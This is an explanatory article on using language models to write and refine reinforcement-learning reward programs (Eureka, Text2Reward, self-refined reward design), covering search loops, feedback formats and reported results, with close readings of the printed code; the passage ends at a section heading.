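# Evolutionary search over reward functions written by language models

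## What problem does searching over reward programs solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, computed by a reward function, and over many attempts it shifts toward the actions that bring higher numbers. For most of the field's history engineers wrote the reward functions, but since 2023 researchers have also used language models to write them as short pieces of code. In the methods covered here, the model writes many reward functions, an agent trains on each one, and the model uses figures from the training to write new versions. The argument for this search is that a reward function is hard to get right, even when it is only twenty or thirty lines of code.

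### A hand, an object and a number

Suppose a simulated robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Many times a second, the simulator produces a *state* consisting of the hand's joint angles, the object's position and rotation, and its target rotation. The *policy*, the trained agent's rule for choosing actions, turns that state into commands for the finger joints. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function turns state and action into a number. A *reward program* is a reward function written as executable code.

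The learning algorithm does not maximise each of these numbers separately. It adjusts the policy to raise their discounted sum over a whole attempt,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a factor a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. (People who write rewards tend to forget the sum, as will become clear.)

A *training run* is one complete training of a policy, from its initial random behavior to its final form. Each run starts from a *random seed*, a number that fixes the chance elements: the policy's initial settings, the starting positions and the exploratory actions. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a reward function is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues normally trained ten agents for every setting and averaged the results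 when they compared reward functions.

The obvious reward for the hand is 1 when the object is within some tolerance of the target and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward matches exactly what the designer wants, but it is often nearly useless for learning. An untrained policy moves the fingers at random and mostly drops the object. Suppose it reaches the target by luck in one attempt out of ten thousand. The other 9,999 attempts all receive a total reward of zero, so an algorithm that improves by comparing better attempts with worse ones cannot distinguish between them.

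People therefore use a *dense* (or *shaped*) reward, which gives a graded signal at most steps. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) prints a program that a language model wrote for this kind of task. Its main *reward component*, meaning one named term of the program, is exp(−20*d*), where *d* measures the gap between the object's rotation and the target. If the rotations are quaternions, the usual four-number format, this component is about 0.71 per step when the object is 30 degrees off target, about 0.05 at 90 degrees, and practically zero at 180 degrees. Another component rewards keeping a fingertip near the object, and a third penalizes spin.

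A revised version of the same program uses 30 instead of 20, which cuts the reward at 90 degrees to about 0.01. The larger number makes the reward more sensitive to error near the target and flatter far away from it, where an untrained hand spends most of its time. The revised program also weights its three components 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The task description doesn't determine any of these numbers.

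### How people choose the numbers

People who design reward functions mostly guess one, train with it, look at the resulting behaviour and guess again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function, and 92% reported using trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards sub-optimal, but the survey reports that four of the 24 had seen no sub-optimal behaviour after training, which leaves 83%. The sample is small, though few people in the field would find the result surprising.

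Better evidence comes from an experiment by Booth and colleagues, who gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning about an hour to design a reward for a toy world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent walks around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to eat as often as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even on a task this small, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. The faults were also easy to miss, because a reward could work in one layout and fail in another. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

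One participant's reward shows how this happens. It gave −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for neither. This looks like a sensible ranking of the situations, but the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step and never going to the food. Most participants (83%) reasoned by ranking situations in this way.

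Seventeen of the 30 participants were doctoral students and twelve were at earlier stages, so some of them may not count as experts. But the world was tiny, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain sparse reward, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. For the robot hand, a sparse reward usually isn't enough, and there are far more than four numbers to choose.

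Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 a form of shaping, or extra reward, that leaves the best policy unchanged. Booth and colleagues note that improvised rewards typically lack that guarantee. A reward also often has to combine several goals in a single number. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk to a heavy package, keep its balance and push the package gently to a goal. If the reward depends mainly on the package arriving, the robot may learn to throw it.

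### The problem in formal terms

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned reward design into a search problem with a definite answer. In the version that Ma and colleagues adapted from this line of work, it has four parts:

- *M*, the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next.
- ℛ, the space of reward functions under consideration.
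- *A*, the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function *R* from ℛ and returns a policy *A*(*R*) trained on it in the world *M*.
- *F*, the task score, which assigns a number to any finished policy. Papers usually call it the fitness function.

The problem is to find the *R* in ℛ that maximises *F*(*A*(*R*)).

*R* and *F* both assign numbers to behaviour, but the policy is trained only on *R*. *F* is used after training to measure how well the policy does what the designer wants. For the hand, *R* is the weighted sum of exponentials above, and *F* might be the share of attempts in which the object reaches its target.

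Training directly on the task score *F* is always an option in the 2009 setting, because ℛ includes rewards that restate it, so the best *R* can never do worse than *F*. It can do much better, because the learner has limited time and explores poorly. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions in an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, where the score counts only meals. The best one also penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward that beat the best meals-only reward included a penalty for thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of this penalty, with a sharp peak at a difference of 0.04, and some rewards made staying hydrated so attractive that the agents drank plenty and ate little. A useful reward can therefore reward or penalise things the designer does not care about, in amounts that would be hard to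 guess.

The definition has shifted a little over the years. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the optimal reward as

r* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the agent's whole lifetime, clumsy early learning included, and the average E runs over many environments and many lifetimes in each. An agent that learns fast scores higher under this definition even if a slower one ends up equally good. Ma and colleagues score the trained policy instead, in a single given environment, which is closer to what an engineer wants from a robot hand. Lee and colleagues keep the same structure and replace *F* with a score for how well the behaviour fits a written instruction.

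One consequence of the formula *F*(*A*(*R*)) is that the score can't be computed from the text of *R*. Somebody has to run *A*, which means at least one training run per reward function. Those runs can take a lot of computing time even in a small environment. Booth and colleagues used a grid of a few dozen squares, and they could train agents on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each, with a simple algorithm that stores its estimates in a table. With neural-network methods, each agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train, so they cut the list to 107 rewards. The full list would have taken at least 108 days for a single algorithm, training one agent after another.

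The other is that the formula includes *A*, so a reward is good only for a particular learner. Booth and colleagues found a reward that led to a mean cumulative score of 232,055 with one standard algorithm, DDQN, and 107 with another, A2C. When they ranked rewards by their results under one algorithm and again under a second, the two rankings were in most cases nearly unrelated. Changing only the discount factor γ or the learning rate changed the rankings about as much. There is probably no single right reward for turning an object in a hand, only rewards that work with a given algorithm at given settings. Finding one by thought alone would require predicting how the training will go.

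### Search before language models

If nobody can predict which reward will train well, the alternative is to try many. Ackley and Littman used evolution to search for reward functions as early as 1991, in a study of how learning and evolution interact. The simplest method is to test nearly every point on a grid of possible values. Singh and colleagues scored 54,000 reward functions this way for a world in which an agent opens boxes to find food, and said that efficiency was not their concern. This method works only when the reward function has very few numbers to set. With nine possible values for each number, a reward function with four numbers has 6,561 versions, and one with ten has about 3.5 billion.

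Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the grid with genetic programming, which scores a population of programs, keeps the better ones, and makes random changes to produce the next generation. His system, PushGP, could in principle express any computable function of the state. In Hungry Thirsty, it found better rewards than the exhaustive search had, using the same two inputs, because it was not limited to a coarse grid of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search relatively little, which Niekum took as a hopeful sign for larger problems. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) published the approach in a journal paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*.

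Evolutionary search over reward programs is older than the language models that now write them. PushGP edited programs without using any information about what their inputs meant, so a random edit was as likely to subtract the water level from the x-coordinate as to do something sensible. Each silly program also took as much training to evaluate as a clever one. Random search is feasible in a small grid, but it looks hopeless for a five-fingered hand with dozens of state variables, though nobody in these papers tried it.

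Researchers also tried other ways to direct the search. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, computed how small changes to the reward function would affect the agent's fitness, then adjusted the reward in the direction that increased fitness. Faust and colleagues (2019) and Chiang and colleagues (2019) had an engineer fix the form of the reward and used evolution to tune its parameters. (Lee and colleagues also count Niekum's work among these template methods, but it used PushGP to evolve whole programs.) For the hand, a template would fix the three components already chosen and leave the values 20, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to be tuned. This makes the search much smaller, but the search can't add a fourth component if one is missing.

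Language models were also first used to design rewards through templates. In Language to Rewards (Yu et al., 2023), a user describes the task in ordinary language. According to Ma and colleagues, one model call then fills in a prose template about the motion the robot should make, and a second call converts that description into code. The code can only call reward functions that people wrote beforehand and set their parameters. The language model has some grasp of what "upright" or "near the object" means, which genetic programming lacked, but the engineer still decides which ideas a reward may contain. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the system for their own tasks, it did about as well as human-written rewards on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and much worse on complex ones. These results call for some caution because Ma and colleagues were comparing the system with their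 own rival method, although they did supply Language to Rewards with components taken from the human-written rewards.

That rival, Eureka, dropped the template. The model receives the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, and writes a reward program of any form. Besides changing numbers, as a template allows, it can replace a raw distance with an exponential or add a component that no engineer had listed. ℛ becomes roughly the set of programs that a competent programmer might write for the task. This set is far larger than the one a template allows, but still excludes most of the nonsensical programs that random code would produce.

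A reward program can look sensible and still be wrong. The spin component in the program from *Eureka* reads like a penalty for turning the object too fast. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and exp(−5(speed − 0.5)) above that, so the penalty is largest just past the threshold and then fades. At a speed of 1.5 it is less than a hundredth of its peak. The variable names suggest that fast spins are penalized, so a reader could easily approve the code. The mistake might spoil the learning, do no harm, or even help the hand turn the object, and the only way to find out is to run the training and look at *F*.

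## How does the Eureka loop work?

In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function *R*, while the simulator *M*, the learning algorithm *A* and the task score *F* stay fixed. GPT-4 was the *backbone model*, the language model that writes and rewrites the programs, in most of the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Its weights never change during a search, so any improvement has to come from what goes into its prompt. One search runs like this:

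1. The model receives a description of the task and part of the simulator's source code, and writes *K* reward programs. Each of them is a *candidate*.
2. A policy trains on each candidate, and *F* measures how well the trained policy does the task.
3. The search picks the candidate with the highest score.
4. A script summarises how that candidate's training went. This summary, the *reward reflection*, goes into the prompt along with the candidate's code.
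5. If the candidate also beats every earlier one, the search saves it as the best so far.
6. The model writes *K* new programs from the new prompt, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

One pass through these steps is an *iteration*. Ma and colleagues drew 16 candidates per iteration and stopped after five iterations. They ran the whole search five times for every task, each time from the beginning, because an unlucky set of first drafts can lead a search to a poor end. Each of these independent repetitions is a *restart*. A single search tests 80 candidates, 16 of them first drafts and 64 rewrites, and the five restarts bring the total to 400 per task. (One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.)

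### What goes into the prompt

The task description is often a single line. For the Shadow Hand, the simulated robot hand from the previous section, the described task is to spin the object to a target orientation. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' official descriptions where they could, but some of these don't match their tasks. The description for DoorCloseInward is about opening a closed door, although the task's name and apparently its score formula indicate that the door should end up closed. A model that followed this description would write a reward for the wrong task, and only the low scores would reveal the mistake.

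The prompt contains the part of the source code that computes the observations, which shows where each state variable comes from. A script removes the rest, including any reward that people have already written. Shorter prompts cost less, and the full code might not fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Ma and colleagues also wanted to keep the simulator's internals out of the prompt so that the same prompt would work with other simulators.

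Eureka also tries the loop on one other simulator, MuJoCo, where the humanoid task stores its whole state in an array of 376 numbers, explained in a long comment. Only a formatting tip was changed. The loop found a reward that got the humanoid to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward. This is only one task, but it suggests that the model can work from a comment about as well as from descriptive variable names like `fingertip_pos`.

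The remaining instructions are the same for every task. The program must return the total reward and a list of its separate components, and it may use only variables that already exist in the environment. The instructions suggest using an exponential to squeeze a component into a fixed range, and they require a named *temperature* for each component treated this way. The temperature sets how sharply the component reacts (20 in exp(−20*d*)). None of the prompts contains the formula for *F*, so the model has to rely first on the task description and then on the figures from training.

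### Why sixteen drafts?

Some of the programs that GPT-4 writes crash. They may name a variable that doesn't exist or mix up data types, and then no policy can train on them. The defence in Eureka is to draw several programs separately from the same prompt. If a share *p* of such programs fails, the chance that all *K* fail is

*p*ᴷ,

because no draft depends on another. When half the programs fail, all sixteen fail about once in 65,000 iterations. When 80% fail, it happens 2.8% of the time, and when 90% fail, 18.5% of the time.

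In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first sixteen programs ran, but a useful search needs more than one. If 90% of programs fail, an iteration produces 1.6 working ones on average, which leaves little to select from. The sixteen drafts also share a prompt, so a confusing piece of environment code raises the failure rate *p* for all of them.

The same arithmetic applies to quality. If one draft in ten is good, sixteen drafts include at least one good one 81% of the time. But finding out which drafts are good requires training policies with them.

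### One training run per candidate

Eureka trains a policy on each candidate reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps by limiting how much each update can change it. Ma and colleagues kept the benchmarks' PPO settings, which suit the human-written rewards. How well a reward works depends on the learner, so this choice probably puts the language model's rewards at a disadvantage. Because the search tests rewards only with this version of PPO and these settings, the rewards it finds may not carry over to another algorithm.

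During the search, each candidate gets one training run with one random seed, and only the final program gets five runs. A mediocre candidate with a lucky seed can therefore win an iteration, and the next sixteen programs will be rewrites of it. The score is the highest value that *F* reaches during the run, so a policy that peaks early and then gets worse still gets its peak score.

Ma and colleagues could afford this many runs because their simulator, Isaac Gym, works on graphics processors and speeds up policy learning by up to a thousand times. (Its successor, which *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes, keeps this design and adds photorealistic rendering.)

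### What comes back to the model

The reward reflection is a list of numbers. For each component of the winning program, it gives the value at about ten snapshots spread over training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for *F* and for episode length.

The model could tell from *F* alone whether a program worked, but not which part of it to change. Ma and colleagues also wanted the model to see how well the learning algorithm being used optimised each component. When they removed the component values and gave the model only *F*, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

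Below the numbers, the prompt gives three rules for reading them:

- If success stays near zero, rewrite the entire reward function.
- If a component's values hardly change during training, the agent cannot optimise it as written. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it, or drop it.
- If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

A person debugging a reward by hand would probably try the same things. The rules don't mention any task, and the model doesn't always follow them, as the examples below show.

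Eureka's pseudocode adds each new reflection to the end of a growing prompt. In practice, Ma and colleagues kept only the initial instructions, the latest winning program and its reflection, and they say this simplification worked well. However, the prompt in iteration 4 then has no record of what was tried in iteration 2, so the model can generate more candidates from an idea that has already failed.

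The next prompt always starts from the winner of the *current* iteration, even if an earlier program scored higher. Suppose the winners of the first three iterations score 6, 9 and 7. The fourth iteration rewrites the program that scored 7. The search still returns the program that scored 9 if no later one beats it, but it no longer tries to improve it. This is wasteful if that program really was better. But each score comes from a single run, so the 9 may have been luck, and a search that always went back to its highest-scoring program could spend its remaining iterations on one that had scored well by chance.

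The term "evolutionary" applies somewhat loosely to Eureka, because each generation has only one parent and the search never combines two programs. A language model reads the parent's training log and rewrites the code, whereas genetic programming makes random edits.

### One step with the robot hand

Ma and colleagues print a complete step of the loop for the Shadow Hand. *F* is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row, and a target counts as reached when the object is within 0.1 radians of it, or about 6 degrees. After each success, the simulator sets a new random target. (The log labels this count a success rate, which is confusing once it passes 1.)

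The program from the first iteration had a single component, the exp(−20*d*) for rotation from the previous section. Training on it went like this:

| Snapshot | Rotation component | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 4.94 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 5.99 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 6.90 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 7.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 8.83 |

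The count peaked at 9.29 between two snapshots, and that became the program's score.

From the fifth snapshot on, the rotation component is flat near 0.34 while the number of successes more than doubles. A hand that reaches nine targets in a row has clearly learned to turn the object, so the second rule, that the agent cannot optimise a flat component, doesn't hold here. The component probably stays flat because the hand keeps getting new targets. A hand that turns the object twice as fast passes through the same gaps in half the time, so it can reach twice as many targets while the component's average value stays the same.

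GPT-4 didn't apply the rule either. It called the rotation component "mostly adequate", took the varying episode lengths as a sign of inconsistent performance, and added a penalty on angular velocity to "reinforce stable spinning behavior". The new program subtracts

exp(−10(*w* − 5))

from the reward when the object's angular velocity *w* is above 5, and subtracts nothing otherwise. The next score was 10.43.

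GPT-4 described the component as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the penalty falls from about 0.37 at *w* = 5.1 to about 0.00005 at *w* = 6, and is practically zero at *w* = 10. The change therefore barely penalizes fast spinning, although it looks like a correct diagnosis followed by a successful repair. The spin penalty in the previous section has the same fault with different numbers.

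This is a reading of the published code, and an experiment could still show that the penalty helps. An object has to pass through the band just above 5 before it can spin any faster, so a penalty there might be enough to keep the speed below 5. The improvement could also be luck, since each of the two scores comes from a single training run. GPT-4 wrote sixteen rewrites in that iteration, presumably for various reasons, and the search kept the program that scored highest. Nothing in the loop checks the reasons, so the higher score doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

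Neither version of the program includes a bonus for reaching a target, an omission GPT-4 didn't mention. If the hand held the object just outside the 0.1-radian tolerance, it would receive a reward of about 0.98 per step, far more than 0.34, and the simulator would never replace the target. In theory, the best policy for this reward therefore reaches no targets, like the agent in Hungry Thirsty that stays at the water and drinks forever. Training evidently never produced this policy, or the hand couldn't hold the object still enough.

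### When the reason and the edit disagree

The appendix to the paper contains more of these exchanges, and in one of them the mismatch is even plainer. In a task called CatchUnderarm, one robot hand throws an object to another. Ma and colleagues started this search from the human-written reward, which took the place of the first iteration's drafts. That reward is equivalent to

exp(−10*d* − 0.2*r*),

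where *d* is now the object's distance from its goal and *r* is the gap in rotation. The log showed that *r* stayed near 2.2 throughout training. GPT-4 applied the second rule and announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part as it was. Its new program works out to

exp(−12.5*d* − 0.1*r*),

which halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. GPT-4 had announced the opposite for rotation and no change for distance.

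The success rate nevertheless rose from 0.33 to 0.64, possibly because the rewrite puts less emphasis on rotation than the human reward did. In this task, *F* counts a success when the object comes within 0.03 of the goal position, and it ignores rotation completely. If this is the reason for the gain, GPT-4 improved the reward by making a mistake in carrying out its own instruction.

Other edits do match their explanations. A simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible was trained on a reward program with two components, the exponential of its speed and the exponential of its torso height. By the end of training, the speed component averaged about 204, while the height component had stayed near 3.3 throughout. GPT-4 wrote that it would balance them, and divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials. For a humanoid with its torso at 1.2 metres and a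 speed of 5 metres per second, this changes the components from 148 and 3.3 to about 2.7 and 1.1. GPT-4 also added a small penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, so the third rule seems to have worked here, though we can't tell from the log which of the changes mattered.

In a third case GPT-4 ignored a rule and did very well. The task, Kettle, needs one hand on a kettle and the other on a bucket, and the spout has to come close to the bucket. The search again started from the human-written reward. Success was zero at every snapshot, so the first rule called for a complete rewrite. GPT-4 kept all three components of the human reward and adjusted their shapes and weights. The success rate of the result was 0.91, compared with 0.11 for the original. (The logged run of the original never got above 0.01, so it was probably an unlucky one, which shows how much a single run can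 mislead.)

The published code suggests what may have gone wrong in the human version. One component rewards bringing the spout to the bucket, but it switches on only when both hands are near their handles. Its value is 0.5 − 2*d*, where *d* is the distance between spout and bucket handle, so it is negative whenever that distance is more than 0.25. A policy that took hold of both handles too early lost reward for it. GPT-4 replaced this component with 1 − 2*d* and multiplied it by five, which makes it positive up to a distance of 0.5 and much larger close to the bucket. In its explanation this is a slight adjustment, and most of the text is about rescaling the other two components. (This too is a reading of the code. Nobody reran the training with only that line changed.)

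Eureka's search needs only some of its sixteen edits to help, for whatever reason, and training runs that show which ones did. A researcher who wants to learn about reward design from Eureka should therefore look at the code and the scores before the language model's explanations.

### What the loop achieved in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten different robots, using a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym, and the other 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks.

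Eureka's rewards reportedly outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, but that figure seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

The average normalised improvement was 52%. The normalised score of a reward is

(score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|,

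where the sparse score comes from training directly on *F*. On this scale training on *F* sits at 0 and a human reward that beats it sits at 1, so 52% corresponds to an average of about 1.52. On a few tasks the ratio became enormous (a program for opening a cabinet reached 11.98), and Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task to a range from 0 to 3 before they took the average.

Eureka scored lower with the weaker GPT-3.5 as its backbone model, but it still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. On the Dexterity tasks that Ma and colleagues selected for this test, starting Eureka from a human reward worked better than using either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suspect that people usually know which variables matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward. The Kettle example fits this idea, since GPT-4 kept the human components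 and mainly changed their proportions.

Ma and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that the search can discover new principles of reward design. They recorded the states and actions from training runs, computed both Eureka's reward and the human reward for each, and measured the correlation between the two. It was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's program gave better results, which they took as a sign of such discovery.

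Another Shadow Hand reward that the paper prints in support, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, seems more likely to have succeeded by accident. The code compares two quaternions by multiplying matching entries and summing the results, which gives 1 when the object is on target and 0 when it is 180 degrees off. The next line is supposed to turn this sum into a distance, but it takes the smaller of the sum and one minus the sum, which is 0 in both cases. The rotation component of the reward is therefore 1 both when the object is on target and when it is 180 degrees off, and about 0.78 at 120 degrees.

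The program may work because every rotation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other. With the opposite sign, the sum on target is −1, the faulty line lets it through, and the component rises to about 1.65, its highest value. A policy could learn the task from that half of the cases. GPT-4 doesn't appear to have intended this effect, since according to the comment in the code, the line is meant to keep the distance between 0 and 1. The search still discovered a program that works, but it would be harder to call this a principle that an engineer could use on the next robot.

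The result that attracted the most attention was pen spinning, in which a simulated Shadow Hand repeatedly turns a pen through its fingers. Ma and colleagues presented it as the first time anyone had achieved this with such a hand in simulation. Eureka first searched for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy was trained on that reward. The policy then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up one spin. After both stages it completed many spins in a row, while policies trained only on random orientations or only on the fixed sequence could not complete one. Eureka wrote the reward, but Ma and colleagues supplied the two-stage training plan and the sequence of orientations.

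## Can a model refine a single reward program instead?

Eureka trains 80 policies in one search and discards nearly all of them. Two other systems keep a single reward program and have the language model revise it in dialogue, so each revision needs only one training run. In *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a person watches the trained policy and tells the model what is wrong. *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaces the person with an automatic test report. Both papers report large gains on some tasks, but the results depend heavily on the first draft and on what the feedback covers.

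### How Text2Reward writes a first draft

Eureka's prompt contains part of the simulator's source code. Text2Reward's prompt contains a summary of the environment, written as Python classes by someone who knows it. One line declares `cubeA` as a rigid object, and a class further down lists the attributes of every rigid object, such as pose and velocity, with a data type and short comment for each. The summary also lists useful functions, such as one that checks whether the gripper is holding an object. This is shorter than listing every variable of every object, but a person has to write it for each environment.

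The prompt contains more advice about rewards than Eureka's does. It lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on large actions. It also suggests nested if-else statements, so that the reward can change between stages of a task. The stages seem to matter. When Xie and colleagues removed every if-else from expert-written rewards, the stripped versions did about as well as GPT-4's drafts on three easy tasks but failed on three harder ones.

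Text2Reward can also add an example to the prompt. It keeps a pool of instructions with tested reward programs and uses the program whose instruction is most similar to the new one. Xie and colleagues removed the target task's own expert reward from the pool so that GPT-4 couldn't copy it.

GPT-4 seems to have copied some reward weights from a neighbouring task rather than tuned them. The expert reward for Pick Cube gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while GPT-4's version gives 2.25 and 0.25. Those are exactly the values in the expert reward for Lift Cube, and GPT-4's program for Lift Cube has the 5 and the 1 from Pick Cube. Xie and colleagues instead take the different weights as a sign that language models can tune such numbers. The drafts written with an example therefore draw partly on the expert rewards they are compared with.

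Before any training, Text2Reward runs the new program and returns any error message to the model, which corrects the code until it runs. Without this step, 13 of 100 programs written without an example failed, as did 10 of 100 written with one. Most failures came from using attributes that belonged to a different class or didn't exist. The repairs brought the error rate close to zero. Eureka deals with the same problem by drafting sixteen programs, but a system that keeps only one has to repair it if it fails.

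### What the first drafts achieved

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 robot-arm tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and stacking cubes. Ten came from the Meta-World benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. On 13 of the 17, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards were similar to or better than policies trained on experts' rewards in success rate and speed of learning. On four tasks, they succeeded more often, learned faster, or both. These results are for GPT-4's first drafts, before any human feedback. Each learning curve averages five random seeds, and training used settings that suited the expert reward. The count of 13 comes from comparing the curves, with no stated threshold for "similar".

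Six further behaviours in MuJoCo, using a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", had no expert reward for comparison. Xie and colleagues watched 100 *rollouts* (recorded episodes of the trained policy) for each behaviour and counted between 94% and 100% as successes.

One of the hopper's tasks was a back flip, and all 100 rollouts passed. Yet the printed program rewards forward movement and fast rotation of the foot joint in either direction, with no term specifically for turning backward. The program's limits on joint angles may have favoured turning backward, or the hopper may have learned to do so by chance.

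### Two rounds of human feedback

The main test of feedback used Stack Cube, in which the robot must put cube A on cube B and let go. GPT-4's first drafts didn't solve this task reliably. Xie and colleagues took three drafts written with an example and three without, and gave each two rounds of feedback. They wrote the feedback themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves, as a user who can't program would.

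The drafts written with an example went from a success rate of zero to nearly 100%, while the others improved less. The experiment was small, with a single task and the system's own designers as the users, but it suggests that a poor first draft limits how much later comments can help.

In the exchange shown in the paper, the first draft gave a reward of about 3 per step for holding cube A in place on top of cube B, and 5 for a stable stack with the gripper open. The trained robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it. The feedback was "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B". GPT-4 raised the rewards to roughly 5 for a stable stack and 10 once the gripper had let go. Letting go already earned more under the first draft, but the larger gap presumably made it easier for the learning algorithm to find.

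After that the robot succeeded some of the time, and the second comment was a request for a denser reward. One of GPT-4's additions rewards an empty gripper for approaching the top of cube B, although an empty gripper should be fetching cube A. An older component of the same size rewards approaching cube A, so the two conflict. The reported success rate still ended near 100%, so, as in the Eureka cases, the search improved despite a doubtful edit.

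A person can also notice that the instruction was unclear. When the instruction was to make the ant lie down, the first policy left it the wrong way up. One comment about which way the torso should face fixed this. A success test written in advance would have caught the problem only if its writer had thought about the ant's orientation.

However, human feedback makes the loop slow, because the person has to come back after each training run. Training one policy on a single GPU took about half an hour on Meta-World and between half an hour and ten hours on ManiSkill2.

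### Replacing the person with a test report

Song and colleagues automated the feedback. Their prompt describes the robot, the task's goals, the available state variables and a few rules, but includes no example rewards. GPT-4 writes one program, PPO trains one policy on it, and a script tests the policy from 100 random starting positions.

Each task has a success condition in *signal temporal logic*, a formal notation for statements about how quantities behave over time. For example, a four-legged robot that has to run must keep its forward speed at 2 metres per second or more from 0.8 seconds until the end at 5 seconds, while staying upright and drifting less than 2 metres sideways. If more than 95% of the test episodes meet the condition, the script labels the reward "good" and the process stops. Otherwise GPT-4 revises the program, up to five times.

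The feedback to GPT-4 starts with the verdict, good or bad. It then gives the number of steps until the total reward levelled off, the average reward and length of an episode, the success rate for each goal, and task-specific measurements such as the robot's average speed in each direction. Unlike Eureka's reward reflection, it doesn't break the reward down into components. But the prompt does include the earlier feedback, which Eureka leaves out. A person still has to choose the measurements and write the success condition for every task.

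Song and colleagues tried this on nine tasks in simulation:

| Task | First draft | Final program | Human-written reward | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Quadruped: keep a set velocity | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Quadruped: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
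| Quadruped: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: keep a set velocity | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

Six of the nine first drafts never succeeded, but after revision all six succeeded at least 85% of the time. The evidence that the revised rewards are as good as human ones is weaker. Song and colleagues say that their rewards match or surpass the human ones on all the tasks, but theirs is slightly behind on ball pushing. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will usually score between about 91% and 99% over 100 episodes, so most of the other differences could be chance as well. Song and colleagues also report only one success rate per program, with no spread across seeds.

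In the running task, GPT-4 copied numbers from the reports directly into the reward. The first report gave an average action size of 2.36, and GPT-4 added a component equal to 1 − (average action / 2.36). The next report gave 2.74, and GPT-4 replaced 2.36 with 2.74. Song and colleagues describe this second revision as increasing the penalty on large actions, but dividing by a larger number makes the penalty about 14% weaker. The same revision doubled the penalty on sideways and vertical movement, which may be why success rose from 90% to 98%.

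In the printed log for the ball-pushing task, the revised programs subtract a variable that they never define, so they wouldn't run as printed. The log for walking to a target lists the same average reward, episode length and training time for three programs with different weights, probably because somebody copied an entry by mistake.

### One program or sixteen?

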